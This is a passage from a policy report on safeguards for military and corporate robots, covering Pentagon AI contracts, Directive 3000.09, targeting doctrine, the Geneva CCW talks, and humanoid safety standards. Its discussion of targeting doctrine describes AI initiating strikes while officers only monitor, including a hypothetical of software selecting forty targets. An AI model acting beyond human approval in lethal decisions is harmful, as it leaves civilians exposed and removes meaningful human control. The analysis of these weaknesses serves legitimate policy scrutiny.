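Other developers accepted looser terms. Press reports in February said that Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to all lawful uses. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion and published part of the text. The department may use the system for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That limit is weaker than it sounds, since the department writes its own policy and Directive 3000.09 does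 not require a person to approve every shot. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater". He was criticizing a direct competitor, but the contract's wording supports at least part of his complaint.

One company's refusal to sell can delay the armed forces and draw attention to a danger, but it can't keep AI out of autonomous weapons for long when its rivals are willing to sell. If a country wants a lasting limit, its legislators have to write one that applies to every supplier and to the armed forces themselves.

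### One command for America's military robots

The Pentagon is also changing who controls robots within the armed forces. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters led by a four-star officer. The command should reach initial operational capability, meaning it can begin its basic work, by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

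Under American law, the Army, Navy and other services normally recruit, train and equip forces, while separate combatant commands use them in operations. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", so that one headquarters could do some of both. Special Operations Command is a precedent, having had its own budget and purchasing powers since the late 1980s. But it is responsible for a limited group of elite units, whereas drones are spreading through almost every part of the armed forces.

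Owen West and Max Strasiser, the officials setting up the command, report directly to Hegseth. They plan to send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. Creating a new combatant command of this kind requires legislation, and in their memo they told staff to consult Congress by the end of December about the command's powers. They added that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." Hegseth might therefore be able to use his existing powers to create part of the command without a vote.

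A single headquarters could set one standard for testing and make it clear who is responsible if a drone fails. But if it also bought the same software for every service, one fault or one intruder could disable drones across the armed forces. To prevent coups, Forethought instead advises dividing command and buying from several suppliers.

It is still uncertain how far the Autonomous Warfare Command would concentrate control over attacks. The mission in the memo is mostly to build and supply uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component command. A general who decides which drones the Army buys has much less immediate power than one who can order all of them to take off, and Congress could write this distinction into law.

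Ukraine created its Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate military branch in 2024, and Russia announced in November 2025 that it had formed a similar one. Ukraine also leaves some drone purchasing to individual units, which earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on drones of their choice in an online market. Units may therefore stop buying a bad design before the whole army is equipped with it. China has not announced a comparable drone branch, but all of its armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

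### Who answers for harm

When several people share control of a robot, each of them can blame somebody else. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found mistakes by Uber, its safety operator and the state. Uber's software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking Volvo had built into the car. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and Arizona had barely supervised the tests.

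Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of role a "moral crumple zone", because the operator takes the blame for a system she had limited control over. An Army board's 2003 recommendation to reprimand the Patriot officer fits the same pattern. Vasquez did neglect her job, but Uber had given her the tedious task of watching a machine that usually worked.

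Civil courts can divide responsibility more finely. In August 2025 a jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed a young woman while the driver was reaching for his phone. The jurors held the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, and ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million as its share of the damages and another $200 million as punishment.

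Victims of military machines can rarely get compensation through the courts. In July 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's automated defence system, Aegis, had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but the crew believed it was diving towards them. Some of the victims' families sued the United States and the companies that had helped build Aegis. In 1992 an American appeals court dismissed the claims against both because the deaths resulted from combat. The United States later agreed to pay the families 61.8 million dollars without accepting legal liability, so the compensation depended on a political decision.

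A fairer rule would match responsibility to control. If an army insists on using a model for every lawful purpose and the developer can't see how it is used, the army should answer for the uses it chooses. The developer should still answer for defects it knew about and concealed. A manufacturer that keeps a remote connection to its robots should be responsible for securing it, and operators should be responsible only for what they had the time and information to prevent.

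Applying such a rule would require a record of who did what, and the party with the most control often keeps that record. Claude's government version, for instance, logs a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores. If the armed forces used the model in a strike that killed civilians, they would hold the evidence of what they had asked it to do.

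## What safeguards exist or are proposed for military robots?

The law of armed conflict already applies to combat robots. Armies add their own rules about which weapons they may build and who must approve them, and governments have spent more than a decade discussing an international agreement. Outsiders often can't check whether an army follows these rules, and some of the rules depend on people having time to deliberate, which they don't in a fast battle.

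### What the law requires

The law of armed conflict binds people and states, not machines, so a war crime carried out with a drone can be the commander's crime but not the drone's. The legal question is therefore whether a commander can use the drone while obeying the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. A weapon that homes in on radar transmitters can usually do this, because few civilians own anything resembling a military radar. It is much harder for a weapon aimed at people, because the software would have to interpret behaviour as well as recognize shapes. A man with a rifle may be a soldier or a farmer guarding his sheep. A civilian who joins the fighting loses legal protection only while taking part, and soldiers gain protection once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

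Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Software can estimate the harm by counting the people in a camera image and calculating how far the blast will reach, but the image doesn't show the target's military value. Destroying a truck carrying bridge sections may bring a large advantage while the enemy is trying to cross a river, and almost none an hour later if the enemy has given up the crossing. A commander can set limits in advance, for example by forbidding a strike if more than two unidentified people are within 50 metres of the target, but those limits make sense only while the battle resembles the one the commander had in mind.

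The principle of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to choose methods that spare civilians. They must also call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian, which is a serious problem if a drone has lost its radio link. Either its software must detect a change such as a child climbing into the targeted truck, or the commander must restrict the flight so tightly that such a change is unlikely. A two-minute flight over an empty minefield might be acceptable, but an hour over a suburb would not be.

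A News points out that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. For this reason, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that such weapons make it difficult to comply with the law. One response is that artillery crews also fire at places they can't see, and the law judges them by what they could reasonably have known. However, those crews know roughly where their shells will land, while someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know where it will strike.

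People can follow all three rules even at the speed of combat if they weigh the attack before launch and the situation then changes little. Checking compliance is harder because an investigator has to find out what the commander knew and what the software detected, and the army that carried out the attack usually holds the records of both.

### Legal review before a weapon enters service

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires similar reviews.

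Lawyers reviewing a weapon that uses learned software need test results from the conditions in which the army plans to use it, because the software can fail in unfamiliar surroundings. They also need to review the weapon again after any important change, because an update may change its behaviour. They can assess a new bullet from its design and a few tests, because it will behave in much the same way everywhere. Governments seldom publish their legal reviews of weapons, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the reviews are.

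The Pentagon is also shortening some weapons reviews. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told lawyers to finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials will issue interim approvals before the paperwork is finished.

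Hegseth has a reasonable argument for haste, since a base may lose soldiers while it waits for defences against drones. Ten days should be enough to review a jammer, but it seems short for a gun that fires automatically into airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, because lawyers would have little time to question the tests. The memo does not change the rules for using counter-drone weapons in operations.

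### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

The most detailed public rules for approving autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it covers must allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The armed services must test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator, so a drone that has lost its link and can't receive them must break off.

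Most weapons that select their own targets also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and before the armed forces put them into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve both times. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research and engineering before development and from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before use.

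At the development stage, the officials must verify that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended limits, takes account of people and objects that are not targets, and reduces the likelihood and consequences of failure. They also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.

Before the weapon enters service, tests in realistic conditions must provide evidence that it works reliably. Trained operators must be able to understand its display and switch its functions on and off. Engineers must show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail. Lawyers then complete a full review.

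The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this process, as the following examples show.

| Example | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that can strike only a truck its operator has marked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that fires at a salvo of missiles while a sailor supervises | No | It defends a crewed ship against equipment |
| Supervised gun on an uncrewed boat that fires at attacking drones | No | It defends an uncrewed vessel against equipment |
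| Jammer that finds and disables enemy radios by itself | No | It uses no lethal or physical force |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank | Yes | It selects targets from a class |
| Sentry gun that selects people and fires at them | Yes | The exemptions for defence cover only equipment |
| Program that recommends targets to a commander | Probably not covered at all | It is not itself a weapon |

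#### Exemptions and the waiver

The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles dates from the 2023 revision. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" is "doing a ton of work". If a robot dog carries supplies through enemy territory, almost any weapon on its back could count as defensive. The army could give it an automatic cannon without senior approval, provided an operator supervised the weapon and it fired only at equipment, which includes enemy tanks with people inside.

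The 2023 revision also widened the exemption for defending bases and ships. A supervised air-defence system can now qualify even if it is far from the base it protects and connected only by a network. If the network fails, the weapon may still fire even if the supervisor can no longer see or stop it. According to Breaking Defense, this could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack. The system could also fire by mistake and kill people, as Patriot launchers did in 2003.

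Any of the officials who conduct the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver applies only to the senior review, so the directive's separate requirements for testing and a legal review still apply. But urgent need is common in wartime, and the directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require the department to publish it.

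Senior officials must also review an approved weapon again if the army substantially changes its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings. This is one of the directive's best rules, because a weapon that is reliable in one place can be dangerous in another. However, officials have to decide what counts as a substantial change, and even a small update may alter a learned model's behaviour in ways nobody expected.

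The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it leaves the research chief to oversee how minimum reliability standards are set. Some flexibility is sensible, since a missile defence on a ship and a drone over a city need different standards. But without published figures, outsiders can't judge whether the officials approved a safe weapon.

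#### Do the reviews happen?

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or the department had waived the review for any that did. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, the Pentagon declined to discuss particular weapons.

The directive also doesn't ban any type of weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, confirmed that year. He added that it doesn't cover early scientific work and experiments. Mary Wareham, a founder of the campaign against killer robots, said it was "not a policy of self-restraint". Paul Scharre welcomed the 2023 text because it finally explained how to carry out a review. The directive sets out a procedure for building autonomous weapons carefully, and its effectiveness depends on the officials who apply it.

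An October 2026 review gave outsiders a rare look at how that kind of system works in practice. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials in charge of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included both weapons and tools for tasks such as identifying targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

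Ten projects are too few to represent 300, some were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. The principles come from a 2021 memo, but Directive 3000.09 also requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical rules. The staffing shortage is more worrying. The office that helps teams apply the principles was authorized to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of those posts by February 2026, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

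The workload is about to grow because the Army's guidance of 1 October 2026 calls for faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems by fiscal year 2028 (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*).

This review takes place entirely outside combat, so the speed of fighting can't make it ineffective. Its weakness is that the Pentagon writes the rules, grants the exceptions and keeps the results.

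### The overdue revision of Directive 3000.09

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered Hegseth to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. By early December, no updated text was public and the department had not announced that it had issued one, so it is not publicly known what has changed, if anything. The department may have missed the deadline or withheld a new version, as it did with its revised targeting doctrine.

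The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gives some idea of what the new directive may contain. Trump wants agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapt commercial and open-source AI. He also wants AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires rigorous testing. The memorandum also forbids arrangements that would let a supplier disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's approval, the power at issue in the Anthropic case.

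These aims can conflict because every test delays deployment. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop could meet this standard. The memorandum does not mention the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the new directive may still include it. Trump also ordered a classified annex on sensitive questions, so part of the policy may never be public.

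A Just Security article recommended modest changes to the Pentagon's policy rather than a new one. It said the Pentagon should specify how narrow a "specific target group" has to be and explain how its categories apply to AI agents that plan attacks and pass them to weapons. The article also noted that, on a natural reading of the current text, the United States does not authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has not directly stated that it isn't using them.

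#### Senator Gallego's objections

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the president's order, concerned that a rushed revision could weaken the testing and review that protect American troops, allies and civilians. He did not object to autonomous weapons as such.

His most original argument is that an accident with a military robot could lead another country to close an American base. The United States depends on other governments to host its troops and let its aircraft fly over their territory, and a government might withdraw its permission if an American robot killed civilians there. An enemy could therefore try to cause such an accident, for example by feeding false data to a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. The enemy would gain far more from the closure of an airbase than from the damage done by one misdirected drone.

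Gallego asked whether the department had studied this danger, and whether it briefs allies when it stations autonomous weapons on their territory or moves them through it. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by software that only recommends targets. The 2023 directive concentrates on weapons, which leaves a gap, because a mistaken recommendation can be as deadly as a weapon's error if the officer who receives it has no time to check it.

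#### What Congress might add

Congress could turn the directive's rules into law so that the Pentagon could not change them by itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee included such rules in its draft of the 2027 defence authorization bill, the annual bill that sets military policy. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft would write the existing review process into law and describe what human judgment requires.

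The Senate draft would require that operators can supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it selected its targets and send operators enough information to monitor it. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures, unexpected behaviour and near misses. A separate clause would prohibit using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

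The records would help most in verifying that the rules were followed. Investigators could compare a commander's orders with what the software recorded, and engineers could learn from a near miss before the same fault killed someone. Manual control is less dependable, because an operator can't take over a drone whose link the enemy has jammed, so the rule would need to specify what the weapon does without a link.

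The committee urged the Pentagon to make the greatest possible use of autonomous weapons, and its Republican majority accepted rules in the draft that largely came from a Democratic bill. But the office that would check the tests faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The legal duty to test weapons thoroughly would have little effect if there were too few testers.

The House committee's shorter version would tell the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, leaving more decisions to the department. Congress has to reconcile the two versions, and in early December the fate of the Senate's autonomy clauses was still unclear. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported at that time on weak support in the bill for a separate proposal, a new autonomous warfare command. The president could create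 that command under existing law, according to National Law Review, but its special budget and purchasing powers might need legislation.

### When AI initiates the attack

American targeting doctrine is the official guidance on how the armed forces decide what to attack. Its April 2026 revision foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor them. According to NDTV, it also says future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It cites speed and the progress of America's adversaries as reasons.

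The doctrine offers a forecast and guidance but does not authorize a particular weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

Directive 3000.09 would be hard to apply to this future. Suppose software identifies forty trucks and assigns a drone to each, while an officer watches and may object. The drones may have avoided senior review because they were approved as semi-autonomous, meaning that an operator selects their targets. If the officer says nothing and the drones attack, the software has selected the targets. The directive forbids commanders from using a weapon outside its approved category without new approval, so this attack ought to require a senior review. But an army could argue that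 the officer selected all forty targets by allowing the attack to continue.

Monitoring also becomes less useful as attacks speed up. If the software proposes forty strikes in two minutes, the officer has three seconds for each, which is enough to notice that a target is in the wrong country but not to check whether the building next to it is a school. Even with about a minute to consider a single aircraft, a Patriot crew mistakenly shot down the British Tornado.

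An army could require an officer to approve each strike near civilians but let missile defences fire at once. This would add some delay where a mistake would be most serious. Outsiders could check whether the army followed the rule only if the system recorded how long the officer had to decide and what information was on the screen. They can't read the current doctrine, because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

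The revision also gives more attention to reducing civilian harm. It appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an Iranian elementary school beside a naval base. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. NDTV does not attribute it to AI, and it is unclear whether the war in Iran influenced the revision. But the case shows why correctly recognizing a military target isn't enough to protect civilians.

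### Rules based on how AI models fail

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues argued in 2025 that general policies alone can't deal with these problems. They want regulation to be based on how AI models behave in practice, with AI researchers helping to write and apply it. Their proposed category of military systems would include the targeting software that Directive 3000.09 probably leaves out.

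The example of a weapon that works in temperate Europe and fails in the tropics suggests what a more technical rule could look like. Officials could approve a drone for attacking armoured vehicles on European farmland in daylight, rather than for "reconnaissance and attack". Before an army used it in a rainforest, engineers would have to measure its errors there. If the errors exceeded a fixed limit, the army would have to retrain the model or leave the choice of targets to people.

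Two teams that give the same model the same images should find the same errors, so a test like this is easier to verify than a requirement for appropriate human judgment. Most of the work also takes place before combat. During an attack, however, the software would have to detect unfamiliar conditions and break off on its own, and models often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

Secrecy is a larger obstacle to outside testing. An army won't readily show outsiders which images confuse its weapons, since an enemy could use those images to design camouflage. Independent engineers with security clearances could run the tests without publishing the details. That might reassure a country's own legislators, but probably not its rivals.

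Passing the test also wouldn't make a weapon lawful. A model may identify every armoured vehicle correctly but fail to detect that one is carrying prisoners. Technical rules can reduce recognition errors, but a commander still has to decide whether an attack is justified.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Many governments support banning autonomous weapons that they consider unacceptable in all circumstances and restricting the others. This would allow a ship to keep its automatic missile defences while prohibiting, for example, a drone whose effects its users can't predict.

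The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It recommends limiting the rest to certain kinds of target, and restricting where, for how long and on what scale armies use them. It also wants people to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene. Stop Killer Robots has a similar position and would prohibit weapons that humans can't meaningfully control.

A strong practical argument for a ban on targeting people is that software is likely to make its worst mistakes when distinguishing fighters from civilians. Opponents can reply that the ban would prohibit even a future weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers, and that an attack on a truck kills its driver even if the driver isn't the target. Many campaigners object mainly to a machine selecting a human being to kill, however accurate it is.

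In September 2026, the UN's CCW expert group adopted a text containing "elements" for a possible instrument, but states have not accepted them as obligations. An earlier draft would have banned weapons that armies can't use lawfully and required human judgment and control over others. This ban would mostly clarify existing law, because a weapon that no army can use lawfully is already illegal. The ICRC proposes a broader ban that includes all autonomous weapons that target people, which would add a new prohibition.

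Restrictions on time and place would be the most reliable safeguard in fast combat. Suppose a commander allows a drone to search two square kilometres for ten minutes and then requires it to land. The drone can still obey these limits if the enemy jams its radio and cuts off human supervision, and nobody has to make a decision in seconds. The limits have a military drawback, because an enemy who learns them can wait until the drone lands.

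No one has a good way to verify compliance from outside. Inspectors can look for chemical weapons by testing samples and counting containers, but they can't tell from a drone's exterior whether its software will search for people. Even if a government let them inspect the code, it could install a different version afterward. For example, Ukrainian intelligence called Russia's V2U drone autonomous, and it can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator, according to Just Security. Russia's rivals have to judge such a weapon from its behaviour and from any drones or parts they recover.

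States could agree to keep tamper-resistant records and give them to investigators after a suspicious attack. This would not prevent the first violation, and a government that had committed a war crime might refuse to cooperate. But a missing record would be evidence that something was wrong.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict these weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach.

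The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Russia obstructed stricter limits by dragging out the talks, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua, which cites The Guardian. LB.ua also lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or were open to a new protocol, although few armies would gain more from better drones.

Press accounts of the conference include little about the opponents' reasons. At the previous review conference, in 2021, the American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text, which it thought would clarify existing law and encourage responsible behaviour. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that Russia traditionally avoids committing itself in advance, and that Russia and the United States have little interest in binding limits because of their large arms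 industries. Distrust is probably another reason. In his June memorandum, Trump accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. A government that believes this will doubt that its rivals would obey a treaty nobody can verify.

Some delegations refused to accept a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference agreed to "develop" one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts now have two years to write it. They will also recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

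Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It urged governments to act on the call for negotiations that 163 states had backed in a General Assembly committee in October.

The outcome goes further than that of 2021, when the parties sent the subject back to the experts and reaffirmed principles from 2019. This time the experts have a deadline and instructions to produce an instrument. But any country that opposed binding rules in November can oppose them again in 2028. A non-binding text could still help armies that want to act responsibly by giving them a common standard for training, testing and records, though it would do much less to restrain an army that expects to win by ignoring that standard.

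#### A treaty without the main military powers

After the 2021 conference, campaigners suggested that willing states could make their own agreement and then pressure the others. Governments had done this with anti-personnel mines after failing to agree on a complete ban within the CCW. Supporters of a ban negotiated one outside the CCW and adopted the Ottawa Convention in 1997. Most countries eventually joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

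Like the mine treaty, a treaty on autonomous weapons could come into force without Russia's or America's consent. It might make these weapons harder to sell and discourage allies from letting others use them on their territory, but it would not bind the countries most likely to build them in large numbers. A nearby threat can also lead governments to leave a treaty they have joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

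Giving up mines is also easier to verify. The treaty's members have destroyed tens of millions of them, and a country that changes its mind has to make or buy new ones. A country that deleted its drones' autonomous targeting software could keep a copy and reinstall it within minutes.

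## What safeguards exist or are proposed for corporate robots?

Safety rules for corporate robots are more exact than those for weapons and easier to enforce. A factory inspector can measure how fast a robot arm moves and how hard it pushes, while outsiders can't tell what a foreign army has set its drones to attack. Companies also have to sell their robots openly, so governments can keep unsafe machines off the market. But engineers developed most of these rules for machines that stay in one place and repeat one task.

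### How a factory makes a robot arm safe

An engineer who installs a welding arm begins with a risk assessment. She lists the ways the arm could hurt somebody, including during cleaning and repairs. For each one, she estimates how bad the injury would be, how often people come near, and whether they could get out of the way. She changes the design to remove the hazards she can, adds guards against the others, and trains workers to avoid the remaining dangers.

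The usual guard is a fence with a gate that stops the robot arm when somebody opens it. If workers need to reach in often, a light curtain (a row of beams that detects anyone passing through) can replace the gate. Engineers calculate its minimum distance from the arm as *S* = *K* × *T* + *C*, where *K* is the speed of an approaching person, *T* is the time the system needs to stop the arm, and *C* allows for how far someone can reach before the beams detect them. With a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, a stopping time of half a second and an allowance of 0.85 metres, the curtain must be at least 1.65 metres from the arm.

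Collaborative robots work without a fence. Some slow down as a person approaches and stop if the person comes too close. Others may touch people, but only gently. A 2016 specification limits steady force to 65 newtons on the face, about the weight of a 6.6-kilogram object, and 140 newtons on the hand. An emergency stop button serves as a backup if the other safeguards fail.

The safeguards must also be reliable. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), written for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, explains that an industrial robot's most important safety functions typically have to reach "performance level d". At that level, a function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous operation.

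### The robot that falls over when it stops

These safeguards rely on a robot being safe once it has stopped. An arm bolted to the floor stays in place when its brakes lock and the power goes off, but a two-legged humanoid needs constant small corrections to stay upright and falls if its power is cut mid-step. Locking its joints may not help, because the rigid robot can still tip over.

Pressing a stop button to protect a worker's fingers from a humanoid robot's hand could make the robot fall on a colleague. The humanoids in Prather and Keller's survey weigh 66 kilograms on average. Lying still on a person, a robot of that weight would press down with about 650 newtons, ten times the force limit for a face, although its weight would rarely rest on one spot. The impact of the fall would add to that force.

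Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the American company dealt with this problem in its humanoid, Digit. At first, an external safety controller supervised Digit, which would fall if it lost communication with the controller. Agility then put a separate safety computer inside the robot and added a "category 1" stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt before cutting the power. This is a clear improvement, but a controlled halt needs working motors, sensors and balance software, and a fault in one of them may be the reason for stopping. Such safeguards are not standard in the industry. According to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, Melonee Wise, then Agility's product chief, told a conference that makers of humanoids lacked even the basic red stop button.

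Failures per hour are also a poor measure of balance, because a humanoid can trip over a cable even when all its parts work. Prather and Keller recommend borrowing from the standards for self-driving cars, under which engineers also look for situations where a working system does the wrong thing. When they wrote, nobody had published a standard test of a humanoid's balance.

#### Instructions nobody assessed

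A risk assessment for a welding arm covers one task. Suppose a household robot can perform 20 actions on 50 objects in 30 places, which makes 30,000 combinations. Spending ten minutes assessing each would take an engineer 5,000 hours, without accounting for who else might be in the room.

People matter most, because they can make a harmless action dangerous. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, a robotics researcher at the University of Pennsylvania gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto a hand. A separate controller that limits speed and force would allow both, because the arm moves just as gently in each case. To prevent the second, the robot must judge the situation correctly, and no one knows how to guarantee that with at most one failure per million hours.

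### A standard for arms and a draft for legs

In February 2025, ISO published a major revision of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers and part 2 is for the companies that install robots, according to ManufacturingTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025). The new version includes the rules for collaborative robots, which used to be in a separate document. It also adds cybersecurity requirements and a method for measuring the maximum force of smaller robots, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. But part 2 does not apply in areas open to the public (ISO, 2025).

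No existing standard fully covers industrial robots that have to balance. According to the proposal for a new one, which the British standards body BSI published, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for personal care robots doesn't apply to industry. Work on the new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so it should appear around mid-2028. Novanta sells robot components and is helping to draft the standard.

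By June 2026 the text had reached the committee draft stage. ISO limits it to workplaces that keep the public out, and excludes military robots and robots that an operator steers entirely by remote control, although a remotely controlled humanoid falls with the same force as an autonomous one.

| Robot | Closest international safety standard | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Welding arm in a factory | ISO 10218 | Little, as long as the task stays the same |
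| Driverless warehouse cart | ISO 3691-4 | Leaves out carts that must balance |
| Humanoid in a closed factory | ISO 25785-1 | Still a draft |
| Humanoid steered entirely by remote control | None made for it | The draft excludes it |
| Humanoid in a home | ISO 13482 | Asks for stability but has no test of active balance |

### European law

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract gives them force. In the EU, the Machinery Regulation will give them force from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers must meet the regulation's health and safety requirements before they sell a machine, and authorities presume that a machine built to the official European standards meets these requirements. Mahler (2024) notes in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the regulation also addresses autonomy and machines with "self-evolving behaviour".

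Under the regulation, a machine may not act "beyond its defined task and movement space". This rule works for a warehouse cart, but it restricts a humanoid very little if the manufacturer defines its task as "housework". A narrower definition, such as "loading this dishwasher", removes the flexibility that customers are paying for.

Most manufacturers are allowed to assess their own machines. According to the British Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), only products on a special list need outside testing, and manufacturers of some of those can avoid it by following official standards. The list includes machines that use self-evolving machine learning for a safety function, but it does not include robots just for being humanoid. It is debatable whether a model that stops learning before the machine is sold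 counts as self-evolving.

#### The AI Act after the delay

The EU AI Act adds duties for developers of "high-risk" AI, who must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and report serious incidents. These duties were due to apply to AI in machines from August 2027, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. High-risk uses such as biometric identification now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. For machinery, the European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that a manufacturer should then need one assessment instead of two.

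AI in a machine counts as high-risk only if the machine is on the list for outside testing and the AI either performs a safety function or would endanger people if it failed. Humanoids aren't on the list, so a humanoid's learned walking program could escape the high-risk duties even if its failure made the robot fall on somebody. The ordinary machinery rules would still apply to the robot. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade expects few machines to qualify at first. Britain plans to bring its own machinery law into line with the EU regulation and is still considering what to require of AI.

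Like the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation has a military exemption, which covers weapons and machines designed specially for the armed forces or police. If Foundation sold its Phantom humanoid in Europe for factory work, the robot would have to meet the civilian rules, but a version designed only for the army would be exempt. A soldier unloading crates beside that version would rely on whatever safety rules the army had set.

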